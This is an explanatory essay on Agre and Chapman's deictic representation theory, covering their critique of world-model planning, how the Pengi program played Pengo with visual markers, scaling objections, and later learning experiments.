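# Deictic representation: Agre and Chapman's agent-relative alternative to world models

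## What is deictic representation, and what was it meant to replace?

Deictic representation is a theory of how an agent (a person, an animal, a robot) keeps track of the things it is dealing with. According to the theory, the agent picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is currently doing, such as "the cup I am drinking from" or "the car I am passing". The agent doesn't need a fixed identifier that stays with the cup no matter who drinks from it or where it is. Philip Agre and David Chapman developed the theory at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s and used it in Pengi, a program that played a video game. Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), sets out the theory at length. He and Chapman meant it to replace a view of action that most of their colleagues took for granted.

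### The planning view

In the view Agre and Chapman rejected, an agent holds a world model, which in the debates of the 1980s meant an internal store of symbols, one for each object, with statements about the objects' properties and relations. Spector's lecture notes on Agre and Chapman, *Situated Activity*, give an example from a video game: block-213 is a block, it is at coordinates 427 and 991, and it is next to bee-23. In classical planning, a planner uses this store to compute a sequence of actions that would reach a given goal if the model were right, and an executive then carries out the sequence. Agre traced this approach to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who held that a plan in the head is essentially a computer program. As Chapman remembered it in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, AI researchers assumed that activity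 came from making and executing plans until 1985, when he and several others independently stopped believing it.

Suppose the goal is ON(A,B), meaning that block A sits on block B. The planner finds the step PUT-ON(A,B) and the executive performs it. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) identify four problems with this approach. Computing such plans soon becomes intractable as the descriptions of actions grow more realistic. Other agents and chance events disrupt the plan partway through. The executive has no understanding of its own, so the plan must spell out every detail. And the scheme doesn't explain how the executive finds out which of the blocks in front of it are A and B. This would be easy if every object carried a bar code, but suitcases in airports and cars in car parks often take work to tell apart.

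Researchers could overlook the gap between symbol and block because they tested their planners in simulation. The simulated world was a subprogram that shared its symbols with the planner, so a command to move BLOCK-A reached BLOCK-A without anything having to look for it. Agre objected that such theories "simply posited" reference, assuming that each symbol stood for its object without explaining the agent's causal connection to that object. Outside a simulation, that connection can be hard to make. You may have to hold the tips of two screwdrivers to a screw to find the magnetised one, or notice which neighbour at a dinner table seems to have two water glasses to find your own.

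Much of this labour would also be pointless. If your roommate finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box, an agent with a symbol for each object has to work out that the box on the table in the morning is CFB-137, not CFB-136. It needs a symbol for every coat hanger in the closet, every coin in a pocket and every page it turns in every book. Agre thought people should have realized from the meaningless numbers on the symbols that they were drawing meaningless distinctions. In *Writing and Representation*, a collection of notes from the same year, Agre (1988) objected more generally to the idea that a representation has a content independent of who holds it, where they are and what they are doing.

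### Entities and aspects

Agre blamed the choice of what to represent. He called a representation objective if it gives each individual thing its own name, whatever the agent's location or purposes. His standard example is first-order logic, the formal language of objects, properties and quantifiers such as "for all x". A deictic representation instead picks out things indexically, by their relation to the agent, and functionally, by their relation to the agent's purposes. Agre thought that dividing the world into objectively defined things rarely helps an agent. He left aside whether objects really exist independently of observers.

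The theory has two basic terms. An *entity* is a role that a thing plays in the agent's activity, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. An *aspect* is a condition of one or more entities that the agent can register, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. Entities need not be solid objects, since one of Pengi's is the-direction-I-am-headed-in. Apparently they need not be in view either, since the later *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) gives the example the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car, which it contrasts with an arbitrary name like FLASHLIGHT-13.

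Agre insisted that the hyphenated names for entities are conveniences for the theorist and that the agent has no such phrases in its head. The agent has a continuing causal relationship with the cup, which its habits, senses and surroundings maintain. Agre spoke of this relationship where other theorists spoke of the meaning of a symbol. He was therefore doing more than replacing a symbol such as CUP-37 with a more descriptive one.

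Agre's own tea drinking illustrates the idea. He kept three identical green mugs in his office, and while he wrote, one of them stood on a coaster a little to his left. He picked it up, drank, and put it back, looking at it when he reached for it or set it down. He also had routines for refilling it, washing it in the kitchen, and leaving it overnight on its coaster or upside down on a towel. Because of these habits, and because mugs tend to stay where people leave them, one of the three was the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. If somebody had moved it, he could have recognised it by colour and shape, but he seldom had to. The same relationship takes effort to maintain elsewhere. Guests at a formal dinner may have to reason and negotiate over whose glass is whose, and at a bar someone has to keep track of the glasses after each round.

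An agent therefore cannot acquire an aspect just by having a token for it. To register that its cup is empty, the agent must check the cup at the right times. Agre applied the same reasoning to whole scenes. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had proposed "frames", stored outlines of familiar situations such as a child's birthday party. A programmer can fill in a generic record for any number of parties, but none of the records will indicate that I am at this party now. Agre's version contains only roles like the-birthday-cake-at-the-birthday-party-I-am-attending.

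### From Monday's cup to Tuesday's

Any theory of representation has to explain how an agent uses on Tuesday what it learned on Monday. In first-order logic, a simple piece of knowledge about cups might look like this:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Cup}(x)\wedge \mathrm{DrinkingFrom}(\mathrm{me},x)\wedge \mathrm{Empty}(x)\rightarrow \mathrm{Refill}(x)\big)$$

To apply the rule on Monday, the agent must determine that the cup in front of it is CUP-37, enter the facts about CUP-37 in its database, match them against the rule, and substitute CUP-37 for x. On Tuesday it repeats these steps with CUP-38. The variable x lets the agent apply what it has learned to a different cup.

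The deictic rule is shorter and has no variable to fill: when the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, refill it. The rule applies to whichever cup the agent is drinking from, and if two cups do not differ in any way that matters to the activity, the agent cannot tell them apart. Agre called this passive abstraction. The agent never forms a generalisation about cups because it never recorded the difference that a generalisation would have to remove. Pengi treats the bees it fights in its game the same way. A planner's world model would name two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and treat an attack on each as a separate episode, whereas Pengi represents whichever bee it is attacking as the-bee-I-am-attacking.

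One reason Agre wanted to eliminate variables was hardware. He assumed the brain was a connection network, made of many simple units with fixed links between them. Letting any variable refer to any object in such a network takes a lot of hardware. One workaround gives every possible pairing its own unit, so k variables and n objects take kn units. A rule that mentions k objects then has up to n^k instances. With three variables and fifty objects, that means 150 units and up to 125,000 instances. A deictic scheme needs one signal for each aspect, however many objects are in the room.

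Some of this saving comes from moving work elsewhere, since something still has to determine which cup is in use. Agre complained that pattern matching only moves the work, but his own scheme also moves it, into perception, habit and the layout of the desk. The advantage of his scheme is that the agent does this work only for the few things it is using, and only while it is using them.

The drawback of deictic representation is a characteristic kind of mistake. Agre was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café when a breeze began to lift the pages, so he set his coffee mug on them. Later he picked up the mug to take a sip, and the newspaper began to blow away. The mug had two roles, as the cup he was drinking from and as the weight on his papers, and when he reached for the cup he forgot about the weight. People forget things for all sorts of reasons, so this story is weak evidence for the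 theory. A second anecdote is better evidence. A friend of Agre's used to visit the office water cooler both to drink when he was thirsty and to wet his nose when it was dry. When the company moved the cooler, he went to the new place without trouble when he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old place when his nose was dry. He knew where the cooler was but used that knowledge on only one of the two errands, as one would expect if he had learned the new location of the place where he drank, rather than of the cooler itself.

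Agre did not think such slips were inevitable. After one, an agent may begin to register a further aspect, that the cup and the paperweight are the same thing. This is a judgement of identity, but the agent makes it only where it has turned out to matter.

### The name and its sources

Chapman and Agre originally called deictic representations "indexical-functional representations". They used that term in a 1986 paper on abstract reasoning, which Chapman has since republished on his website, Meaningness, and again in *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987), which presented their program. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman told the podcaster Brian Marick that "indexical functional" was a mouthful, so he suggested "deictic" as a condensation and Agre agreed. Both names appear in their September 1988 memo, and Agre settled on the shorter one in his thesis a month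 later. In linguistics, "deictic" means much the same as "indexical", a label for expressions like "this" and "now" whose reference depends on the occasion, so the new name drops the functional half of the idea. Chapman has come to regret the word "representation" as well, which he told Marick is misleading here.

The idea had older roots, mostly outside computer science. Agre and Chapman took from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) the claim that people's basic way of being in the world is absorbed involvement in a task, as when an experienced driver gives driving no thought until something goes wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later judged that their program had not captured what Heidegger meant. Agre and Chapman also learned from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that analyses recordings of people talking and working together, that all speech and action depend on circumstances,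 not just a handful of words. Aspects are closely related to the psychologist James Gibson's affordances, the features of things that invite a certain use, as a handle affords grasping. Chapman now says that Pengi's aspects were affordances. The philosopher John Perry had argued that some beliefs move people to act only in indexical form. In his example, which *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) retells, a shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket to find whoever is making the mess, and stops to check his own cart only when he realises "I am making a mess." Philosophers still dispute the point, and Perry himself opened a journal issue on the question, *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). Agre drew on a narrower remark by Brian Cantwell Smith, following Perry, that indexical representations are efficient because the same one serves in many situations.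 He and Chapman then extended indexical representation from "I" to things such as cups and bees, and built purposes into it.

### Objections and replies

Audiences regularly asked Agre how his scheme would handle an agent that needs to tell individuals apart. Pengi's bees are interchangeable, but one might be especially dangerous, and people are not interchangeable. Agre replied that naming something is the easy part of keeping track of it. Following one monster in a video game is nearly impossible, and calling it BEE-34 does not help. When an individual matters and looks like the others, people mark it or put it in a special place. They learn a person's name only once that person matters to them, and they often remember how they met an acquaintance whose name they have forgotten. Agre granted that unique names are sometimes useful, but he held that they belong to natural language, a complicated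 social resource that an agent uses on top of deictic representation, and should not be built into the foundations.

The reply is a good argument against treating names as an easy solution, but it is weaker when two things look alike, play the same role and differ only in their history. For example, one of two identical cups may have held bleach. An agent that sees them side by side and has marked neither can tell them apart only by keeping a record of which is which, and the early theory had no place for such a record. The 1986 paper on Meaningness states plainly that in an indexical-functional scheme "things that look the same are the same", and that the agent cannot represent permanent objects. Agre answers that people arrange their surroundings so that such cases seldom arise. This is a claim about how often the problem comes up in daily life, and it is plausible for kitchens and offices.

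Logicians objected instead that first-order logic could express every deictic statement if it had a constant "I" for the agent, like the "me" in the rule about cups above. Agre did not deny this, but he answered that expressive power is overrated. A formula can state that I am drinking from x, but it doesn't explain how I stay in touch with x, and positing a link between "I" and the agent only repeats the original fault. He conceded that merely expressing an idea in deictic terms doesn't help either. So the dispute is mostly about the mechanism that connects the agent to objects, rather than the notation. His criticism would apply to a list of hyphenated names without a worked-out account of perception, but not to a logical system that had one.

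Agre gave a similar answer to people who wanted to call entities variables. A variable relates two things inside a machine, itself and its current value, while an entity relates the agent to something in the world. Later work has not always kept this distinction. *Representing Inferences and their Lexicalization* (2021), a paper on language understanding, borrows the-cup-I-am-drinking-from as an "indexical functional variable" whose values the system manages automatically. The paper keeps the economy of Agre's idea by stating each action once for whatever fills the role, but the automatic management of values is the part he thought a theory had to explain.

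Agre acknowledged that he had left much undone. His scheme has no formal semantics. He was open to one, but it would have to give a central place to the agent that owns the representations, and most existing semantic theories did not. The tokens have no internal structure, so nothing in the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty indicates that it concerns the same cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach. The scheme also allows only one object per role, which commits Agre to the claim, which he called strong, that an agent must deal with several objects that fit the same role one at a time. For activities that need more, he expected agents to also use something like inner speech.

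The theory also gives little guidance on which roles to represent. A designer could choose the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, the-china-tea-cup-I-am-drinking-from or the-container-I-am-ingesting-from, and the choice determines how widely the agent applies what it learns. An agent that represents the container will apply its lessons to soup bowls too, while one that represents the china cup won't apply them even to a paper cup. Agre required only that the agent be able to detect the category when it needs to and that the category reflect what the thing is for. Designers had to settle the rest by studying the activity itself. For Pengi, he and Chapman did that study and made the choices by hand.

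## How did Pengi play a video game without a world model?

The activity they studied was playing Pengo, an arcade game from about 1982. Chapman told Marick that the original was no longer around, so he rebuilt it from memory. The player looks down on a maze of ice cubes and steers a penguin through it with a joystick and a button for kicking. Bees hunt the penguin and can kill it by stinging it at close range or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill a bee only with an ice cube. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something, and it kills any bee or penguin it hits. The player wins by killing all the bees.

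The bees drift toward the penguin, change direction at random every few seconds, and kick a cube at the penguin if they happen to be in position. Even this simple behavior is enough to ruin most plans. Suppose you plan to sneak around behind a certain cube and kick it at a certain bee. Before you get there, that bee may fly off, another may come into range, or a bee may kick the cube away. Agre thought that a player who followed such a plan rigidly would probably lose, but that one who only reacted to trouble would also do badly, since winning takes some idea of what you are trying to accomplish.

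Chapman recalled in his doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), that he had wanted a game too complex, uncertain and fast for planners. A typical screen holds about 250 objects. Recording their positions takes at least 250 statements, and recording basic spatial relations takes a few thousand. The creatures move about twenty times a second, so a program with a complete model would have to update hundreds of statements every second. The game therefore suits Pengi's approach by design, and success at it is weak evidence about slower tasks. Agre would have preferred to simulate making breakfast, but he and Chapman couldn't build an adequate simulator.

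### The machinery

Pengi has a visual system, a central system that selects actions, and a motor output of three wires, which carry the joystick position and the kick button signal.

Pengi's visual system follows a theory that the vision researcher Shimon Ullman published in 1984. Ullman proposed that people find out specific facts about a scene by combining a small set of built-in visual operations into visual routines. Chapman describes one of Ullman's examples, a routine for telling whether a point lies inside a closed curve. The visual system spreads "colour" outward from the point, stopping at any line, and then checks a spot known to be outside the curve. If the colour has reached that spot, the point is outside too.

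Agre kept the visual operations from Ullman's theory but explained their sequence differently. Ullman treated a visual routine as something like a stored computer program. Pengi's central system instead chooses its visual operations anew on every clock tick, so a routine is just a pattern that recurs as the central and visual systems interact.

Pengi has about twenty visual operators and six visual markers. A marker is a pointer that the visual system places on something in the scene, and it follows that thing if it moves. Some operators place markers, for example on a bee, on a moving object near another marker, or on the first object in a given direction. Others return facts about the marked objects, such as whether two of them are close together, whether one is moving toward the other, or whether the space between them is empty. The central system receives no information about the screen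 except these short answers.

The central system is a combinational circuit of several hundred logic gates. Its outputs depend only on its present inputs, so it can't store a list of bees or a note of which step it has reached. When the nearness operator returns "yes", the circuit therefore needs a way to tell whether the operator was comparing the penguin with a bee or with a cube. For a while Agre and Chapman gave the circuit some latches, which are one-bit memories, but they then found it was enough to keep each operator's result available for one extra tick. This lets the circuit combine a new result with the earlier ones that led it to run the operator.

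### One attack, step by step

Agre works through a simple case with a penguin, a bee and two ice cubes, one of them in line with the bee. When the game starts, Pengi has placed no markers. One operator constantly checks whether marker 0 is on the penguin. The first result is "no", which triggers a second operator that puts marker 0 on the penguin. From then on the result is "yes", so the second operator never runs again, and marker 0 follows the penguin for the rest of the game.

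By convention, marker 1 belongs on the current bee, the one that Pengi is attacking or running away from. The circuitry uses marker 2 to maintain this convention. On every other tick, marker 2 jumps to a moving object near the penguin. On the ticks in between, the circuitry tests whether that object is a bee and is nearer to the penguin than the bee under marker 1. If so, marker 1 moves onto it. The designers could add further tests, such as one that prefers a bee that is attacking over one that is running away.

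A particular bee is the-bee-I-am-attacking because Pengi keeps a marker on it. A circuit moves the marker when a different bee becomes more important.

Marker 3 tries out nearby ice cubes as projectiles. The circuit accepts a cube under three conditions. The space between the cube and the bee must be empty. The cube must not already be moving. And the bee must not be both closer to the cube than the penguin is and heading toward it, because the bee might then arrive first and kick the cube at the penguin. Agre's code waives the third condition if the penguin is already in line with the cube. In logical notation:

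$$\text{accept} = F \wedge \neg M \wedge \neg\,(N \wedge T \wedge \neg A)$$

F means there is free space between the cube and the bee, M means the cube is moving, N means the bee is nearer to the cube than the penguin is, T means the bee is heading toward the cube, and A means the penguin is in line with the cube. A few gates can compute this. Pengi also constantly checks that the bee is still in line with the cube, since cubes slide only horizontally or vertically.

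The penguin has to reach the cube. Two copies of a direction operator return where the cube lies relative to the bee and where the penguin lies relative to the cube. If the penguin isn't in line with the cube, the circuit moves it into line. If it is, the circuit runs it toward the cube. Once the penguin is next to the cube, it kicks the cube. Other circuitry handles cases where the penguin starts on the wrong side and has to go around.

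Pengi has the penguin align with the cube, run to it and kick it without keeping track of steps. Each action has its own condition, and the penguin's movement makes one condition false and the next one true. A penguin that starts out in line with the cube skips the aligning. If the bee moves out of line partway through, the conditions for the attack fail and the penguin stops attacking, with no plan to cancel or repair. If the bee comes back, the attack resumes from wherever the penguin is by then. Human beginners often keep going in the hope that the bee will return, as Agre did himself, but he and Chapman never programmed Pengi to do this.

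A more dangerous bee can also interrupt the attack. When marker 1 moves to the new bee, all the circuitry that was dealing with the old one immediately applies to the new one, because none of it referred to a particular bee. Agre calls this passive abstraction.

Pengi's defence works the same way. In an example that Chapman gave Marick, the penguin, a cube and a bee are in a line. The penguin and the bee move at the same speed, so whichever is closer to the cube gets to kick it. If the bee is closer, Pengi has to move the penguin out of the way. If the penguin is closer, Pengi runs it to the cube and kicks. The relevant aspect is whether the bee on the other side of the cube is closer to it than I am.

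### A trick that looks planned

Often no cube is in line with the bee. Pengi can then kick one cube against another so that the first stops in line with the bee, move the penguin behind it, and kick it again. Agre called this Pengi's best trick and said that nobody could win without using it regularly. A planner would treat it as a sequence of four steps. Agre and Chapman list them for one layout: go to the left of the first cube, kick it, go above it, and kick it again.

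Pengi has no such sequence. It makes the first kick because its visual operators have found an arrangement on the screen in which both paths are clear and a second cube is in position to stop the first. While the cube slides, a marker follows it. An operator starts from that marker, moves in the cube's direction, and puts another marker on the first object in the way. Agre calls this object the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with. Once the first cube has stopped, Pengi's circuitry detects a cube in line with a bee and attacks with it. It would do the same if the penguin hadn't put the cube there. A planner's executive would make the second kick because its step counter had reached that step, and Agre thought this was a poor reason to act.

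Agre acknowledged that he and Chapman had foreseen the trick and built the circuit to perform it, so it is fair to ask whether the circuit is itself a plan. He replied that calling it one would stretch the word until it was nearly useless. Pengi does take the future into account. Its tactics depend on what usually happens next in the game, and its visual operators can test where a cube will end up before the penguin kicks it. When another researcher, Firby, attributed to Agre and Chapman the view that complex activity needs no anticipation of the future, they corrected him in a footnote.

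Pengi can carry out a tactic more flexibly than a planner, but it has no general way to work out a new one. A planner with the rules of the game and enough time could in principle discover that one cube can stop another, whereas Pengi relied on its designers to discover this.

Some of Pengi's patterns of play are simpler and depend less on what its designers foresaw. Spector gives the example of two rules: run away when something is chasing you, and kick through a wall of ice if you run into one. A penguin that follows both will repeatedly run and kick its way through the maze, although neither rule contains a loop. Agre and Chapman called such a pattern a routine. It arises from the rules and the maze together, and the agent doesn't need to represent it.

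### Sharing the visual operators

Each copy of an operator can do only one job per tick, but playing Pengo involves many jobs. On the same tick, Pengi may need the nearness operator to check whether the bee is close to an obstacle and whether the penguin is close to its projectile. Agre called this competition for operators the hardest part of building the central system, particularly for this game.

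Agre and Chapman settled most conflicts with a scheme of proposals and objections. One patch of circuitry proposes an action, such as moving a marker to a bee, and the action goes ahead unless another patch raises an objection that stands. On the first tick, for example, the search for the penguin blocks the search for bees because both need the same operator. Scouting with marker 2 has low priority because it can wait a couple of ticks, but it can't wait much longer. The programmers had to make many such judgements by hand. A queue of waiting requests would not have helped, because the operations in a visual routine have to follow one another closely.

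Where this became too complicated, they duplicated the operator. Pengi has two copies of the operators that compare distances and check alignment, and it computes directions for about half a dozen pairs of markers at once. It also has two copies of the operator that moves one marker onto another because, as Agre admitted, he and Chapman didn't have the patience to arbitrate between its two uses. These copies made Pengi a less realistic model of human vision. Agre suspected that it could judge more spatial relations at once than people can.

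Agre found it encouraging that deciding where to look, the one serious difficulty in writing Pengi, was also the main difficulty in playing Pengo. When the action gets fast, Pengi doesn't get to use its scouting marker, and a bee can sneak up on the penguin. Agre often lost the same way himself. The parallel is suggestive, but the difficulty also comes from doing without a world model. A program that did the work of keeping a stored model up to date could look up both distances whenever it needed them, whereas Pengi has to schedule when to look for each.

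### Memory, markers and the screen

Pengi's central system has no memory, but its visual system keeps state. Chapman stressed this in reply to the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that systems of this kind would need impossibly large circuits. Because of this state, Pengi can act differently on identical sensor readings, and Chapman objected to people calling it "reactive". If two bees are on the screen, for example, what the penguin does next may depend on which of them marker 1 is already on. Agre noted that Pengi can reconstruct much of what it was doing from the positions of its markers. Its memory consists only of six markers and one tick's worth of old results.

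One objection is that markers are variables under another name. Agre replied, as he did about entities, that a marker connects the agent to a thing in the world. This answer is only partly convincing. Pengi's operators take markers as arguments and act on whatever the markers are on, and moving marker 1 to the position of marker 2 is much like assigning one variable's value to another. Chapman later wrote that the simplest way to store a marked location would be a register holding its coordinates, which is close to what a programmer means by a variable. The real differences are that vision keeps a marker on its object as the object moves, and that Pengi has only six markers. Pengi moves a marker from one candidate to the next and never has to match a rule against every bee and cube on the board.

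Another objection is that the image of the screen is a world model, and that Pengi runs simulations on it when it checks where a cube will go. Agre conceded that the line between simulation and visual routines is "not as clear-cut as it appears". But he held that an image is a poor world model because it records only intensities of light, without identifying objects or how they are related, and because it depends on where the viewer is standing. He admitted that Pengi's own viewpoint never changes.

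Pengi's simulated visual system read the game's internal data instead of an image, because Agre and Chapman lacked good enough vision software. It used the data to calculate what each visual operator would have returned. The data included a record of every bee and cube, so the computer did contain a complete world model, and Pengi's operators consulted it on every tick. This is uncomfortably close to the practice Agre criticised in planners, whose simulated worlds used the same symbols as the planners themselves. The important difference is that Pengi's central system never received the records. It received only a few bits from each operator, and the designers tried to limit the operators to what a real visual system could plausibly compute. Pengi therefore shows that a circuit can choose good moves from a small set of visual facts. It did not test whether a machine could extract those facts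 from an image in time, although Chapman thought this would be fairly easy for a flat, brightly coloured game.

### How well it played

Agre judged that Pengi played a little better than he did, winning from time to time and usually putting up a good fight, but he also called it a relative beginner. Chapman, an expert at the game, used tactics too subtle for the two of them to describe, let alone build in. Decades later, Chapman told Marick that Pengi was "superhumanly good in some ways, and terrible in others". It could track more moving objects than a person can, but it was much weaker than a reasonably competent human player because it had few routines. He and Agre had expected to add many more after publishing their first paper. But Agre then had to finish his doctorate and Chapman wanted to take the research in a different direction, so they abandoned the program.

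These verdicts are impressions of Pengi's play, not based on a count of games. Chapman likewise based his claim that no planner could survive in Pengo on the game's size and speed, rather than on a comparison of programs. The claim is plausible for the planners and computers of the 1980s.

Several simplifications helped Pengi. Its visual system could tell bees, penguins and cubes apart in a single operation. Agre defended this by saying that the arcade game gave them distinct colours, shapes and movements. Agre and Chapman specified most of the gates individually and wrote all the visual routines themselves, so the program could not improve with practice. Chapman accepted this as one of the best criticisms of Pengi, along with its restriction to one game and its inability to detect some kinds of novel situation.

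The whole board was also always in view, so Pengi never had to turn around, search behind something, or remember things it could no longer see. Agre expected that other activities would require the central system to have its own memory. Pengi looked down on the screen as a human player does, though many people assumed that it saw the maze from the penguin's position. The "I" in the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking stands for the penguin that Pengi controls.

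## Does the approach scale, and can a program learn it?

Pengi needed several hundred logic gates to play one video game. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that circuits of this kind would become impossibly large on harder tasks. His target was the universal plan, which fixes in advance what an agent should do in every possible situation. Suppose the agent has n sensors that each read yes or no, and a actions that it can take or leave. It can then face 2^n situations, and the number of possible universal plans far outruns the number of ways to wire up g gates:

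$$\text{plans} = (2^a)^{2^n}, \qquad \text{circuits} \le 16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

Each plan needs a different circuit, so the size of the circuit for a typical plan grows exponentially with the number of sensors. With a single action, twenty sensors require about 31,000 gates and forty require about 15 billion. The calculation assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings alone determine what to do.

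Ginsberg's example was nine labelled blocks that an agent must stack to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways, and a universal plan needs an action for each. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had produced such a plan, but only by adding sensors built for the problem, such as one that reported how much of the word was already in place. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes picks a poor action. He thought this was reasonable for a video game, but not for tasks where an agent should be able to do better by thinking longer.

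Chapman replied that the calculation is about arbitrary functions, and that by the same reasoning vision would be impossible, since the work would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, so many combinations of readings never occur and many others call for the same action. Pengi's markers also carry state, so Pengi can collect facts one at a time instead of mapping one enormous reading to an action. Chapman cited a result by John Tsotsos that vision without state, and without limits on the possible images, takes exponential circuitry, while a little state makes the complexity linear in the number of pixels.

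Ginsberg had allowed that a particular universal plan might be compact, but he wanted its defenders to show that it was. Chapman did this for Ginsberg's own example with a program called Blockhead.

### Copying a stack of blocks

Blockhead copies whichever stack of blocks is farthest to the right. Chapman described it working on a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10^56) ways. Blockhead's central system has 152 gates. Its visual system has five markers and can find a block with a given label or move a marker a set distance, across empty space to the next object, or onto another marker.

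Blockhead first puts a marker on any block. It moves the marker down until it hits the table, moves it back up one block, and then jumps it to the right until there is nothing left to jump to. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy. If that block is labeled "e", Blockhead searches for another "e" and marks it. It moves a third marker up from this second "e" until the marker is in mid-air, then back down onto the top of the heap. If the second and third markers coincide, the block is clear. If not, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats the process until that marker is over empty space. The other two markers keep track of the table and the top of the copy.

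This procedure doesn't depend on the number of blocks. When Blockhead digs out a block, it doesn't matter which blocks were on top of it, so Blockhead never distinguishes most of the 10^56 arrangements. A large number of arrangements therefore doesn't require a large circuit, just as a short program can sort a list that has equally many possible orderings.

However, this task has a simple procedure that works from any starting point and never requires looking ahead, since any block in the way can go on the table. Ginsberg also mentioned chess, where moving one piece by a square can change the best move completely, and Blockhead doesn't show that the approach works for tasks like that. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial program that he had written in a day. Like Pengi, it read the simulator's data instead of an image. His article doesn't explain how the search for another "e" avoids the one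 in the original stack, which looks the same. He agreed that many tasks require plans, but he thought that adding a planner to a reactive system would combine the worst features of both.

### Taking instructions

Agre had treated names as a matter for language. In his thesis, Chapman tested how language could work with deictic representation. His program, Sonja, can use short instructions from a human adviser as it plays Amazon, a game in which a warrior explores a dungeon, shoots monsters and picks up useful objects.

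In Chapman's example, the adviser tells Sonja, "Go in and get the amulet." One amulet lies outside the room and two lie inside. Sonja searches the screen for an amulet that is in a room, picks one, and heads for the doorway. A ghost is in the way, so Sonja kills it first. The adviser then suggests using a knife. A knife can open a locked door or kill a monster, and since there is no door to open, Sonja throws it at a demon. Sonja has picked the wrong amulet, and when the adviser says, "No, the other one!", Sonja goes to the other amulet in the room.

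Sonja works out what "the amulet" refers to from what is on the screen and what it is doing, without a permanent name for either amulet. This is good evidence that deictic reference can support simple commands. The game made references easier to resolve, because one amulet is as good as another and the adviser usually means the nearest object of the right type. Sonja processes almost no grammar. Chapman was its only adviser, and he found the range of instructions it could take "annoyingly limited".

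Sonja was more complex than Pengi mostly in its vision and in how it registered aspects. Chapman had expected the circuitry that chooses between actions to become much more complicated, but it didn't. He concluded that choosing what to do is easy once you know what is in front of you.

### Fifty tools

*Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (Rhodes, 1995) describes another problem, found in a related design, that arises when an agent has many different things to handle. Pattie Maes built agents out of small modules, one for each action, and used Agre and Chapman's indexical-functional aspects to avoid variables. A module such as "get the nearest object" works well if any object will do. But a robot that needs a hammer for nails and a screwdriver for screws must have separate modules for getting the hammer, getting within reach of it and finding out where it is, and three more for the screwdriver. The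 number of modules is the number of actions times the number of objects, so a robot with three actions and fifty tools needs 150.

Rhodes's remedy was a slot, which he called a pronome after an idea of Marvin Minsky's, that holds whichever tool the agent is attending to. One module can then get any attended tool, and each tool needs only one module of its own, which puts it in the slot. The robot now needs 53 modules. But it must attend to the hammer before it reaches for the attended tool, so Rhodes added ordered lists of conditions to keep such steps in sequence. His program could still repeat a failed action forever. A module for pounding nails could also keep the slot occupied when no hammer was available, blocking every other module that needed a tool.

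Rhodes compared his slot to the way early programmers passed values to a subroutine by leaving them at a fixed place in memory. The slot is effectively a variable, though the agent has very few of them. Pengi had something similar from the start, because its circuitry for attacking bees works on whatever marker 1 is on. Rhodes's complaint is therefore a good objection to a scheme that builds a separate circuit for every role, but a weaker objection to one with movable markers.

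### Learning with markers

Chapman thought that the ability to learn skills might fix the weaknesses he had conceded in Pengi, including its restriction to one game. He had already tried to build a learner, WOMBAT, in 1987. It was supposed to learn a game in which robots march toward the player across a grid. It combined search with a neural network that learned from the results of its own moves. After an hour it was playing no better than chance, and Chapman gave up when he realised that each attempt to fix it could take days.

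Chapman had hoped to use WOMBAT to test his ideas about markers, but never got that far. Another researcher, Mozer, had trained a network on the same game and noticed that a plain map of the board was a bad input. The right move depends on where the robots are relative to the player, and a network that sees only board positions has to learn the same response separately for each part of the board. Mozer adjusted the map by hand before giving it to the network. Chapman expected markers to solve this problem, because they describe a scene independently of its position.

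Markers create a problem called perceptual aliasing, in which situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, illustrate it with an agent that has to pick up a green block after clearing away anything on top of it. The agent sees only the block it is looking at. When that block is red, the agent should pick it up if it is on top of the green block and otherwise look for the green block, but the two cases look the same.

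This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Many of these programs estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation. An agent that can't tell two situations apart makes one estimate for both, which may be wrong for both. Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard met this problem in 1991 in early work on a learner that directed its own attention with markers. They introduced the green-block task, and their algorithm, Lion, dealt with aliased situations by avoiding them. Andrew McCallum later gave the agent a short memory of what it had just seen and done. If it has just looked up from a green block, it can tell that the red block is on top.

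### A disappointing experiment

Finney and colleagues tested whether deictic representation helps learning programs that are not tailored to it. They compared three agents on the green-block task. One had an arbitrary name for each block and could see all the blocks at once. A "focused" deictic agent had a focus of attention and one extra marker, and saw the colour of only the block in focus. A "wide" deictic agent saw the colour of every marked block. Both deictic agents chose where to look and where to put their markers.

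With a neural network as the learner, the deictic agents did worse than the agent with names, even though they had far fewer possible observations. The agent with names had about 10 billion in the smaller of two block worlds and about 3 trillion in the larger one, which had an extra block. In both worlds, the focused agent had 512 and the wide agent had 4,096. The deictic agents did even worse with the extra block, which should have favored them because it didn't increase their number of possible observations. A different learner, which grew a decision tree, helped the deictic agents learn faster at first, but they never did as well as the agent with names had done with the neural network.

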